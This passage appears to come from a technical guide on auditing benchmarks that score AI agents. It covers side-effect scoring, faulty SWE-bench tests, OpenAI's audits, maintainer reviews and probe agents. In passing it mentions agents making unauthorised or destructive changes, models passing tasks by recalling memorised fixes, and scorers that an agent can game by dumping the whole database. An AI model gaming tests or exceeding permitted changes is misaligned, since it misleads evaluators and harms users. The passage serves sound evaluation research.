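Using a model to judge side effects saves the benchmark's author from listing them, but it depends on the model noticing the problem. Abrich cites a test in which the best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly identified the mistake in only 24.1 percent of 232 runs labelled as having bad side effects. The faulty examples were made by swapping instructions between related recordings, so real cases may be easier or harder to spot. Where a program can compare the state before and after a run, it is safer for the program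 to find the changes and for the model to judge only whether each one is acceptable.

### Effects that leave no trace in the saved state

A program can put into Δ only the changes it can detect. Comparing databases misses an email to an outside address, money spent on another company's website, and a secret the agent reveals in its reply. Pysklo and colleagues deliberately leave out notifications because the agent cannot see the ones the software sends internally. If Dana's calendar sent its notices internally, run 3, which notified nobody, would look identical to run 1.

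The log of the agent's actions can fill much of this gap. The scorer takes each logged action with an outside effect, records what it did and whom it reached, and adds it to the changes found in the database:

Δ = Δ_state ∪ Δ_log

The two bounds then apply as before. SABench uses only the log. For each successful action that changes something, it lists the tool, the action, the record, the fields and whether the effect reaches anyone outside the workspace. Of the 421 unauthorised changes it found, 170 reached someone outside.

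A log and a database comparison give different results when an agent corrects its own mistake. If the agent moves the wrong meeting and immediately moves it back, the database comparison shows no change, but the log shows two unauthorised changes. If nobody noticed, the database comparison is the fairer basis for the score. If the calendar sent out notices each time, Priya and Tom received two confusing messages, and the log is the more accurate record of what happened.

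Logs can also miss side effects. SABench ignores actions that return an error, which is reasonable in a simulation where an error means nothing happened. But a real payment can go through even if the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent then tries again, it pays twice, but its own log shows only one success. For payments, the scorer should therefore use the log of the service that receives them. This is easy in a simulation, where whoever builds the benchmark also runs the service.

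A blocked attempt changes nothing, so it doesn't belong in Δ, but it may still be worth recording. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) counts destructive commands, whether or not they succeeded, separately from the damage. The damage matters for deciding whether the user was well served, but the attempts are better evidence of what the agent might do in a system with weaker protection.

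Disclosure is the hardest side effect to score because the log records the words an agent sent but not what they reveal. The same database study was meant to measure whether protected records leaked into the agents' output, but that part of the scorer was never built. A simple version plants an invented phone number in a customer's record and searches every outgoing message for it. It has to take the recipient into account, since the number is harmful only in a message to someone other than its owner. It would also miss paraphrases, such as a description of where the customer lives, so a person or a model judge would have to look for those.

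### Who decides what is permitted, and what it costs

The task's author writes P, but the user and the operator determine what belongs in it. The two annotators who check the answer key can also note which extra changes they would accept, though they will not always agree. SABench treats sending rescheduling invitations to outside partners as unauthorised when the user asks only to move a meeting. In the example with Dana, notices are required because of company policy. Without that policy, readers might disagree about whether the agent should send them. An author who can't settle the question can specify in the request whether to send notices, or put them in P so that an agent passes with or without them.

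*Task Success Is Not Enough* shows how much the choice matters by rescoring the same runs under more generous policies.

| What the scoring forgives | Runs with an unauthorised change |
|---|---|
| Only marking an email as read while handling it | 15.2% |
| Also marking any other email as read, and comments or status updates on a ticket the agent may already edit | 15.2% |
| Any extra change to a record the agent may already edit | 13.3% |
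| Every change that stays inside the workspace | 7.6% |

Ignoring routine bookkeeping changes hardly affects the rate of unwanted side effects, but ignoring all internal changes halves it. The models' ranking stays similar, though not identical. As with corrupt successes, the rate means little without a list of what it counts.

The researchers also asked three people to judge 106 changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and the majority agreed with the program on 72 of those. In the other six cases, the majority would have allowed a change that the program had flagged, which suggests that the default policy was slightly too strict. The remaining 28 changes had no clear majority.

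A policy can also be so strict that it forbids part of R, and then no agent can pass. *Permission Denied* (2026) checks for this by replaying each task's reference solution under the strictest policy before testing any agent. If the solution no longer works, the researchers try to write a new one that complies.

Most of the work is in building an environment that can record changes reliably. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) puts AppWorld at about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months of work. To avoid building such an environment, the paper uses a language model to infer the final state from the log of messages and tool calls. Its language-model judges agreed with human experts in more than 90 percent of cases, but the inferred state can contain mistakes that a real database would not.

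Once the environment exists, listing P takes less work than it first appears. Benchmark designers can write it once per template, as SABench does with 47 templates for its 201 tasks, and ignore fields such as timestamps in every task. *GroundEval* (2026) drafts the scoring conditions from a recorded run and has a person correct them. This saves typing, but the draft may include unwanted changes the recorded agent made, and a tired reviewer may leave them in. *MultiVerse* (2026) uses no list. A model judge compares the agent's changes with a human reference and infers how strict to be, so the standard may vary between runs.

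An easier way to get a fixed list is to start with an empty P, run several agents, and have someone judge each extra change they make. At two minutes each, SABench's 421 flagged changes would take one person about 14 hours, or less if identical changes are grouped. As with severity weights, the person should not know which model made each change. *MAC-Bench* (2026) shows how to test the finished list. It ran its scoring program on 12 permitted alternatives to the reference results, all of which passed, and on results with planted inconsistencies, such as a housing transfer that left the tenant's old unit assigned, all of which failed.

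## Checking the tests that score coding agents

Two correct fixes for the same bug rarely use the same code, so a coding benchmark can't grade an agent by comparing its files with an answer key. Instead, it runs tests, which are short programs that call the repaired code with a chosen input and check the result.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, set the pattern. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task began with an issue, in which a user reported a bug or asked for a feature, and ended with a pull request, in which a developer submitted a fix that the project accepted. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It then writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code, without seeing the tests. OpenAI describes two sets of them:

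- tests that fail on the old code and pass after the original fix
- tests that pass both before and after the fix

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets. The tests that go from failing to passing should show that the agent solved the issue, and the others check whether the patch broke anything else in the program.

The user who opened the issue wants the problem solved and usually doesn't care how, but the developer wrote the new tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a long discussion that the agent never sees. The tests can therefore be too weak, so that a wrong patch passes, or too narrow, so that a correct one fails.

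### A wrong patch that passes and a right patch that fails

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a weak test in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. A correct repair drops every point that lacks either coordinate. One agent cleaned the two columns separately instead, roughly like this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
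y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError("Columns differ in length")
```

The original test has missing values in both x and y, and the patch passes it. When Yu and colleagues removed values from x only, the patch stopped with an error. The result could be worse if x lacks a value in one row and y lacks one in another, because the lengths would match and the code would pair coordinates from different points without any warning.

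For a narrow test, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, give an example from the web framework Django. A form for choosing dates crashes if someone submits an enormous year. For other invalid dates, the form already returns whatever the user submitted, so an agent might sensibly treat the new error in the same way:

```python
try:
    date = datetime.date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
except (ValueError, OverflowError):
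    return f"{y}-{m}-{d}"
```

This stops the crash. The hidden test, slightly simplified, is:

```python
assert widget.value_from_datadict(huge_year) == "0-0-0"
```

The issue never says what the form should return, so only an agent that happens to choose "0-0-0" passes.

A test can even contradict the issue. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the user asks for the program's data to go into a folder under `~/.local/share`. The test requires the cache folder instead. None of the 30 leading agents passed. Once Aggarwal and Hu relaxed the test to accept other sensible locations, all 30 patches passed.

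A reader can look for narrow tests by listing every name, value, order and message the tests require, and marking each as stated in the issue, determined by existing code, or open. For each open item, the reader describes a reasonable repair that makes a different choice. If the tests would reject that repair, they are too narrow. Aggarwal and Hu give language models much the same instructions. To look for weak tests, the reader can write a patch that handles only the example in the issue and see whether it passes.

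### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove such faults. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people judging each one, and kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other model developers to do the same.

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) had serious faults.

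| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | A pylint test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
| Tests check behaviour beyond the issue ("wide") | 18.8% | A pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

Both narrow and wide tests make correct patches fail. The 59.4 percent applies only to the tasks OpenAI checked, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500. If their tests rejected every correct patch, no agent could score above 83.6 percent without guessing or remembering the missing details. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent.

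OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training, and narrow tests make this worse. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its recorded reasoning mentions that Django may have added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model equally good at repairing code that had never seen Django's release notes would probably have scored lower.

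Epoch AI still tracks scores on the benchmark, but its page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Anthropic has kept reporting its results with a footnote about memorised problems.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. People listed the requirements for each task and described any new functions, so that agents would have less to guess. Five months later, OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

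OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

| | Review by AI agents | Review by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Agents inspected the code and ran tests, several times per task; a researcher then decided | Five engineers per task formed a view before they could see the automatic analysis |
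| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
| Tasks with weak tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent. It sorted the faults into four classes: tests that are too strict, instructions that omit something the tests require, tests that cover too little, and instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour. The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74 percent of cases. The engineers tended to find several faults in one task where the agents named only one.

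Agreement on these tasks is not evidence about the other 445, which neither review covered, so the true share could be higher. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish per-task labels, which would let other people test the estimate.

Agents can still pass a "broken" task. OpenAI estimates that 30 percent of the tasks are broken. If agents failed all of those, no score could exceed 70 percent, but the best model scored 80.3 percent. If the estimate is right, that model must have passed about a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of those passes. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated detail or remembered the original fix.

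Other auditors have reached similar totals with different methods. Aggarwal and Hu used two language models to check whether each task's tests would reject a reasonable repair, and counted a task only if both models flagged it. This method flagged 35 percent of SWE-Bench Pro and 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that earlier evidence had classified, it flagged 89 percent of the faulty ones and 4 percent of the sound ones. Those tasks were clear cases, though, and the sound ones all came from SWE-bench Verified, so the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown.

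### Repairing the instructions or the tests

In October 2026, the benchmark's owners published a repaired version. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) changed 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

| Main fault | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
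| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Faulty grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 includes 223 tasks in which only the grading files changed, for example to stop the program from running a whole project's tests, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 30 percent. The top two rows contain 156 tasks, or 21 percent of the original set.

Dan and colleagues changed the instructions to fit the tests rather than loosening the tests. When a test checked for unstated behaviour, engineers added that behaviour to the instructions. They dropped the task if the test checked how the original developer had happened to write the code, because stating that requirement would have given away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the repair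 only if that solution passed. Because the second engineer didn't know the answer, they couldn't unconsciously use it to fill gaps in the instructions.

In one task, the program should list the applications installed on a Mac. If it can't read an application's name, it should use the name of the application's folder. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the correct answer in the test was "Sample", and no agent had ever passed. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems in the paper's comparison solved the task.

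On the repaired benchmark, the best system solves 99.4 percent of tasks, failing only four. It is unlikely to solve 99 percent of ordinary GitHub issues. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that explicit requirements reduce ambiguity but also change the task. Many real users describe a problem in only a few lines, which are harder to work from than a complete specification.

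Loosening the tests leaves the original request unchanged but can let wrong patches through. For example, the relaxed pylint test accepts any absolute path that includes the name pylint and is outside the old locations. Aggarwal and Hu concede that a patch storing the data in `/tmp/pylint` would pass, although nothing in the issue supports that location.

The same faults affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. To show that a test was too narrow, an AI agent had to write an alternative fix and run it against the tests. The audit found 1,091 tasks, or 48 percent, whose tests reject at least one correct fix. A model that finds such a fix during training gets no reward for it. Adding the missing requirement to a task without revealing the solution was difficult, and only 184 of 588 attempts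 passed the final checks.

### Rerunning old patches on better tests

Agents' patches are often public, so researchers can improve the tests and score the same patches again. Yu and colleagues did this in 2025 with UTBoost, a tool that had a language model write extra tests and looked for patches that behaved differently from the original fix. Two of the researchers then decided whether the original tests were inadequate. The team found 36 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the same source.

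They also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. In some Django tasks, it mistook a test's description for its name, so the benchmark looked for a test called "Regression for #9362". Together, the weak tests and the reading errors caused 345 wrong patches to count as passes.

Correcting these errors changed 18 of 44 positions on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified. The top six agents on Lite kept their places. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0 percent, ahead of devlo with 54.2 percent. Amazon's agent lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left them tied at 53.6 percent.

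*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead researcher, went much further. It had a model write tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never reached. The model also wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote new tests to catch them. About one in five of the passing patches by 30 leading agents failed the stronger tests (2,184 of 11,041), and the agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points.

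Stronger tests can easily become too narrow, because the model writes them with access to the original fix. The researchers found this problem in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected it by hand. One of their own examples is still debatable. For a Django issue about passing the database password through an environment variable, 25 patches failed a new test because they did not convert a numeric password to text. The researchers' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so another reviewer might reasonably call the new test too narrow.

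Aggarwal and Hu also reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, on tasks whose tests were flagged as too narrow. After a model loosened those tests, 61 percent of the patches passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so for comparison they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 percent of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the 61 percent are probably wrong patches. If all of them were correct, each of the 30 leading agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

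A published score contains errors in both directions, which partly cancel. Correcting only the weak tests understates agents' ability, and correcting only the narrow ones overstates it.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a perfect set of tests would leave out much of what a project wants from a patch. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, also have to read the code and keep it working for years. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports how four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects judged 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

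METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below their test scores on average. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

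The maintainers gave three kinds of reason: some patches did not solve the issue, some broke other code, and some worked but were too long or did not follow the project's conventions. Patches with either of the first two problems are false passes by almost any standard. Tests can't detect the third kind of problem because they only run the code and check the results. A patch can still pass if it copies the same ten lines into four places, changes unrelated files or leaves the documentation out of date.

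Whether poor quality makes a pass false depends on whose request counts. The user who reported the bug may be satisfied with clumsy code that works, even if the maintainer is not. The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after comments. METR suspects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems. But the comparison was also lenient, because METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though projects normally require them.

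The size of the gap is also uncertain because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that the rate is much higher, and that up to 35 percent of the 30 leading agents' failures might pass looser tests. METR's check was small and not random, and it included neither Django nor pylint. Its maintainers could also reject a working patch for its style. If maintainers would have accepted more of the failed patches, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

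### Whether imperfect tests can still rank models

Someone choosing between two models may not care whether the true scores are 60 and 55 or 80 and 75. METR itself says that benchmarks carry useful information for comparing models. For the order to be right, the errors have to affect both models about equally. If *e* is an agent's share of false passes minus its share of false fails, then

reported difference between A and B = true difference + (*e*_A − *e*_B)

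Equal errors cancel, however large they are.

The evidence supports relying on the rankings for large differences between agents. An agent near the top usually stays in the upper part of the list when the tests change. A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists have the same order, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the original order of 30 agents and their order after UTBoost's corrections, and 0.82 after the stronger SWE-ABS tests. The scores that Aggarwal and Hu publish for looser tests give about 0.87.

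Small differences between agents' scores are less reliable than large ones. The table gives the scores of five of the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified under the SWE-ABS tests and under Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests.

| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Looser tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 87.8% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 86.0% |
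| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 84.4% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 83.8% |

Rovo Dev ranks last of the five agents under the stronger tests and second under the looser ones. The five original scores span only 2.4 points, while the loss from stronger tests varies by 4.6 points among these agents and the gain from looser tests by 3.4. Across all 30 agents, the gain from looser tests varies by 5.4 points. A lead of less than about five points could therefore come from the tests alone, even without the variation between repeated runs that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

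The errors are also systematic. Narrow tests favour models that remember the original fix, and none of the tests measure code quality, which differs between models. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. When scored by the automatic tests, GPT-5 came second of five models with 39 minutes, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 50. When scored by the maintainers' decisions, GPT-5 fell to 2 minutes, behind two older Claude models, while Sonnet 4.5 stayed first with 8. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the change in ranking is only suggestive.

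Newer benchmarks try to avoid the problem from the start. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from old pull requests, and wrote each scoring program by hand to check what the code does rather than how it does it. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), an outside audit of test quality, kept 110 of these tasks but only 461 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro.

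DeepSWE also separates models more widely. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 led with 70 percent, 16 points ahead of the next model, although the leading models had looked close on other leaderboards. Better scoring may be one reason, but harder tasks would also spread the scores. Datacurve also says that SWE-Bench Pro's scoring was wrong in about a third of the runs Datacurve reviewed, a finding that favours its own product. Each of DeepSWE's 113 tasks is worth almost a percentage point, so a few faulty scoring programs could still change a close ranking.

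On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the two best systems score 99.4 and 99.1 percent, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues say that such small gaps do not reflect ability, so they also report a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 percent. They chose these tasks partly because at least two of five model families had failed them, which could bias the set against the families whose failures were used to select it. The Hard set still does not separate the top four systems.

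## Testing the scorer with agents whose right score is known

An auditor can check whether a coding benchmark's tests are too weak by submitting a patch they know is wrong and seeing if it passes. The same approach works for any scoring rule. A probe agent is a simple script that does the same thing every time, so the auditor can work out its correct score before running it. Because no model is involved, a different score from the rule means that something is wrong with the rule, the task or the script.

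Five probes are worth running, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| What the probe does | Right score | What another score reveals | What the right score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | A task that anyone can pass without working on it | Whether a slightly busier agent would pass too |
| Lists every possible answer | 0 | A text check that ignores whatever surrounds the answer | Whether the check accepts a single wrong answer |
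| Replays the reference solution | 1 | A broken environment, scoring program or answer key | Whether the reference solution is what the user wanted |
| Solves the task correctly by another route | 1 | An answer key that is too narrow | Whether the rule rejects other correct solutions |
| Reaches the correct result, but with one deliberate defect | 0 | A missing check | Defects that nobody thought of planting |

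One script can run the idle agent on a whole benchmark without calling a language model. Planting defects takes the most work, because someone has to read each task to decide what a realistic defect would be.

### An agent that does nothing

On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues ran an agent that ends every task immediately. It passed 6 percent of the retail tasks and 38 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 35 percent of the airline tasks for an agent built on GPT-4o. The idle agent still scores 38 percent on the airline tasks when an agent must pass a task on every one of several attempts. Real agents lose points on that measure because their behaviour varies.

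Zhu and colleagues describe this as a 38 percent overestimate, but that doesn't mean τ-bench inflates every agent's score by that much, since an agent that correctly refuses the customer's request should pass the same tasks. The 38 percent is better understood as a baseline, the score an agent gets by doing nothing. If an agent passes 30 of the 50 airline tasks, including all 19 that the idle agent passes, it has passed only 11 of the other 31.

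Tasks that pass if the database is untouched can also affect comparisons between real agents. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) regraded τ-bench runs that had never reached the scoring step, and most of one agent's gain came from these tasks.

An agent that does nothing passed 4.4 percent of WebArena's tasks. Some of the tasks are questions with no answer, for which the correct reply is "N/A", but the model judge also accepts an empty reply.

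The way an idle agent stops can decide its score. According to *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), τ²-bench scores a run only if the agent or the customer ended it. An idle agent that waits for the step limit therefore gets 0, which can be mistaken for evidence that the scoring rule detects idleness. The same condition spoiled one of the paper's experiments. Controllers trained to choose an agent's next action handed over to a human in all 6,771 decisions, because only a handover ended the run in a way that could earn a score. An auditor should therefore test one idle agent that ends the conversation immediately and another that stays silent until the step limit.

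*ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research work, includes a similar test when each task is built. Its model judge scores an empty submission, which should get close to zero, and a fabricated one that looks complete, which should score clearly below real agents' work.

### An agent that lists every possible answer

If a scoring rule searches the agent's messages for a string, an agent that prints the whole database will usually include it. Zhu and colleagues tested such an agent on τ-bench, and it passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. The idle agent also passes most of those tasks. Printing the database added only one airline task and about four retail tasks to the idle agent's passes, so the text search is a much smaller problem than the tasks that need no work.

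A benchmark can prevent such passes by asking for the answer in a separate field and comparing the entire field with the key. The instructions must then state the format, or correct answers will fail because of their formatting.

An agent may pass a task just because the answer is easy to guess. Some τ-bench tasks require only a string such as "4", which many replies contain by chance. KernelBench, which asks agents to write fast code for graphics processors, has a similar weakness. It runs the agent's code and a reference program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. One function it tests is relu(x − 2), which subtracts 2 and turns any negative result into 0. If every random input is below 2, the right output is always 0, so code that ignores its input and returns 0 passes.

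Testing with an agent that lists several answers won't reveal a scoring rule that accepts a single wrong answer. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The answer key gives 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total, and the model judge marked this correct.

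### A replay of the reference solution

The reference solution should always get full marks. If it doesn't, an agent's failure on that task means little until someone finds out why. Zhu and colleagues found that four of the ten benchmarks they assessed had no reference solution that could run automatically.

OSWorld was one of the four. Of its 46 Chrome tasks, 13 had stopped working because the scoring code relied on the layout of live websites, which had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of a leading open-source agent by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28 percent of 46, the estimate is right only if the agent would otherwise have solved every broken task. A replay would have found the breakage only if someone had repeated it after the websites changed.

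Replaying the reference actions is less informative on τ-bench because the expected database is produced by those same actions. The replay's final database therefore matches the expected one even if the actions book a ticket for the wrong passenger. The replay script also has to send any required strings, since the reference actions contain no messages.

Each run is worth scoring twice, because scoring can change the environment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in τ-bench. To work out the expected result, the scoring function replays the reference solution in the agent's environment, and it never restores the agent's database. The first score is correct, and τ-bench's own program uses only that one. Chen's separate program scored each run again after the session had ended, when the environment already held the reference solution's result.

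Chen's program recorded a success rate of 94.3 percent across 4,320 runs, but the rate was 65.5 percent when Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database. The fault had added between 24 and 34 points to each agent's score and changed which agent came first. Testing an agent that does nothing would have exposed the fault, because that agent would have passed even tasks that require a change.

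A successful replay can also show only that the scoring is consistent, because a rule with a wrong answer key would reproduce its scores equally well. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents in company systems act only when authorized, recomputed the scores of all 10,350 recorded runs and got the same result each time.

### A second correct solution

A solution that differs from the reference but also meets the task specification should get full marks too. BIRD, a benchmark in which models write database queries, asks for the name, independence year and surface area of the country with the smallest population. Zhu and colleagues give two reasonable queries for this:

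```sql
SELECT Name, SurfaceArea, IndepYear FROM country
WHERE Population = (SELECT min(Population) FROM country)

SELECT Name, SurfaceArea, IndepYear FROM country
ORDER BY Population LIMIT 1
```

If two countries tie for the smallest population, one query returns both and the other returns only one. BIRD compares the results with those of its reference query, so it marks as wrong whichever version its annotator did not choose.

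*SENTINEL* (2026) found similar cases in the banking tasks of τ-bench's latest version. One tool has an optional field for a reason, but none of the bank's documents specifies what to write there, and the reference solution leaves it empty. An agent that gives any reason therefore produces a database that differs from the reference and fails. The database also logs what customers do with their own tools, so a correct run can fail because the simulated customer looked up a card number. The researchers changed both tools in their own copy so that one stores a default reason and the other logs only customer actions that change data.

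The best second solutions come from outcomes that independent annotators write down before seeing the answer key, because a solution adapted from the reference will usually share its assumptions. A pass shows only that the rule accepts that one solution, so it makes sense to choose one that differs from the reference wherever the specification leaves a choice.

### A correct result with one deliberate defect

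In mutation testing, software engineers check their tests by planting a fault in a working program and seeing whether any test fails. An auditor can check a scoring rule the same way by taking a run that deserves to pass, changing one thing that matters, and seeing whether the score drops to 0. If it doesn't, the auditor knows which defect the rule missed, because only one thing changed.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench's scoring rule by introducing defects into a passing run. They separately corrupted one database change and replaced a required answer with a wrong one, and the run scored 0 each time. The rule therefore works as designed for these defects. But a run whose only defect is a return filed without the customer's consent still passes.

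The same researchers' ComtradeBench, a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service, did badly on the same test. Its scoring program gave correct records and invented records the same score, 0.987 out of 1. An empty file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648, while correct records lost 0.398 if the description contradicted them. The program was grading the agent's account of the data, so Zhang and colleagues now compare the records themselves with the known correct ones.

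A good set of defects includes a wrong value, a missing change, an extra change, a repeated change and a broken policy rule. Repeated changes, for example, exposed the double payment requests in AppWorld.

Chen also tested the probes by planting the same 21 defects in the scoring software of three versions of the benchmark. Eight probes, including an idle run, a reference solution and an answer in an acceptable alternative format, caught 56 of the 63 cases. None caught a scorer that matched numbers too loosely. One way to test for this defect would be a run that reports $54.40 where the answer key has $54.04.

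### Telling a refusal from silence

The idle agent passes so many airline tasks because the right response to them is a refusal, and refusing and doing nothing both leave the database unchanged. If the task also has no required strings, a refusal and silence get the same score.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard has the same problem. It tests whether models call software functions correctly, and it counts any reply without a readable function call as a correct decision not to make one. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports a score of 100 on this measure that falls to 87.5 when the scorer reads calls more leniently.

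A pair of tasks can separate refusing from doing nothing. Suppose an airline allows cancellations only within 24 hours of booking. In both tasks, a customer called Nadia asks to cancel her flight to Boston and says she can't remember when she booked it. Her instructions and her opening message are identical. Only the booking time in the database differs, so the agent has to look it up. An agent passes the pair only if it passes both tasks. With a database comparison alone, the results are:

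| Agent | Booked 3 hours ago | Booked 3 days ago | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Refuses every request | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Cancels every booking | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Checks the time, and goes silent if it is too late | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Checks the time, and explains the refusal if it is too late | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With the pair, an idle agent no longer gets credit, but an agent that leaves Nadia without an answer still passes. The task with the older booking must therefore also require the agent to tell her it cannot cancel the flight. A model judge can check this from the messages. Alternatively, the benchmark can give the agent a tool for recording a refusal and its reason, so that refusing changes the database. This makes scoring easier, but the agent can also tell from the tool that refusing is an option.

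*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 such pairs, whose two tasks differ by a single change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent that always acts and one that always refuses both score 0 on pairs, and one that chooses at random cannot exceed 25 percent on average. Stopping silently does not count as a refusal. For tasks that should change something, a program checks whether the agent took the critical action, a model judge reads its final message, and the two results must agree. This catches agents that cancel a flight, discover that they can't rebook it and only then decline. For the 132 pairs that ask only for information, the judge decides alone, so its mistakes become errors in the score.

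The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of the pairs. This is not comparable with an ordinary pass rate, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of passing each task would pass only 64 percent of pairs if its errors were independent.

The wording of a task can also reveal which version it is. In 63 percent of Liu and colleagues' pairs, the reason not to act is visible in the request or the list of tools. *DEPUTYBENCH* avoids this in 140 of its 142 pairs by giving the agent identical starting text in both versions, as in Nadia's case.

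### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues ran the idle agent as part of a wider review, published in July 2025. They studied 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used, along with earlier reports of faults, and turned what they learned into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has three parts:

- Task validity has ten items. They cover the tools, the environment and the setup, for example whether a program clears old data between runs and whether a reference solution exists.
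- Outcome validity has 20 items, grouped by scoring method, so that a benchmark has to meet only those for the methods it uses.
- Benchmark reporting has 13 items, for example whether the developers publish their scoring code and report how an idle agent does.

Three of the outcome items concern rules that compare end states, and each of these items corresponds to a probe. Three of the assessed benchmarks use such rules.

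| Item | Matching probe | τ-bench | WebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key includes every state that success can produce | Second correct solution | Met | Met | Met |
| The rule checks irrelevant parts of the state as well as relevant ones | Deliberate defect, in the form of an extra change | Met | Not met | Not met |
| The expected state is too complex to reach by a trivial change | Idle agent | Not met | Met | Met |

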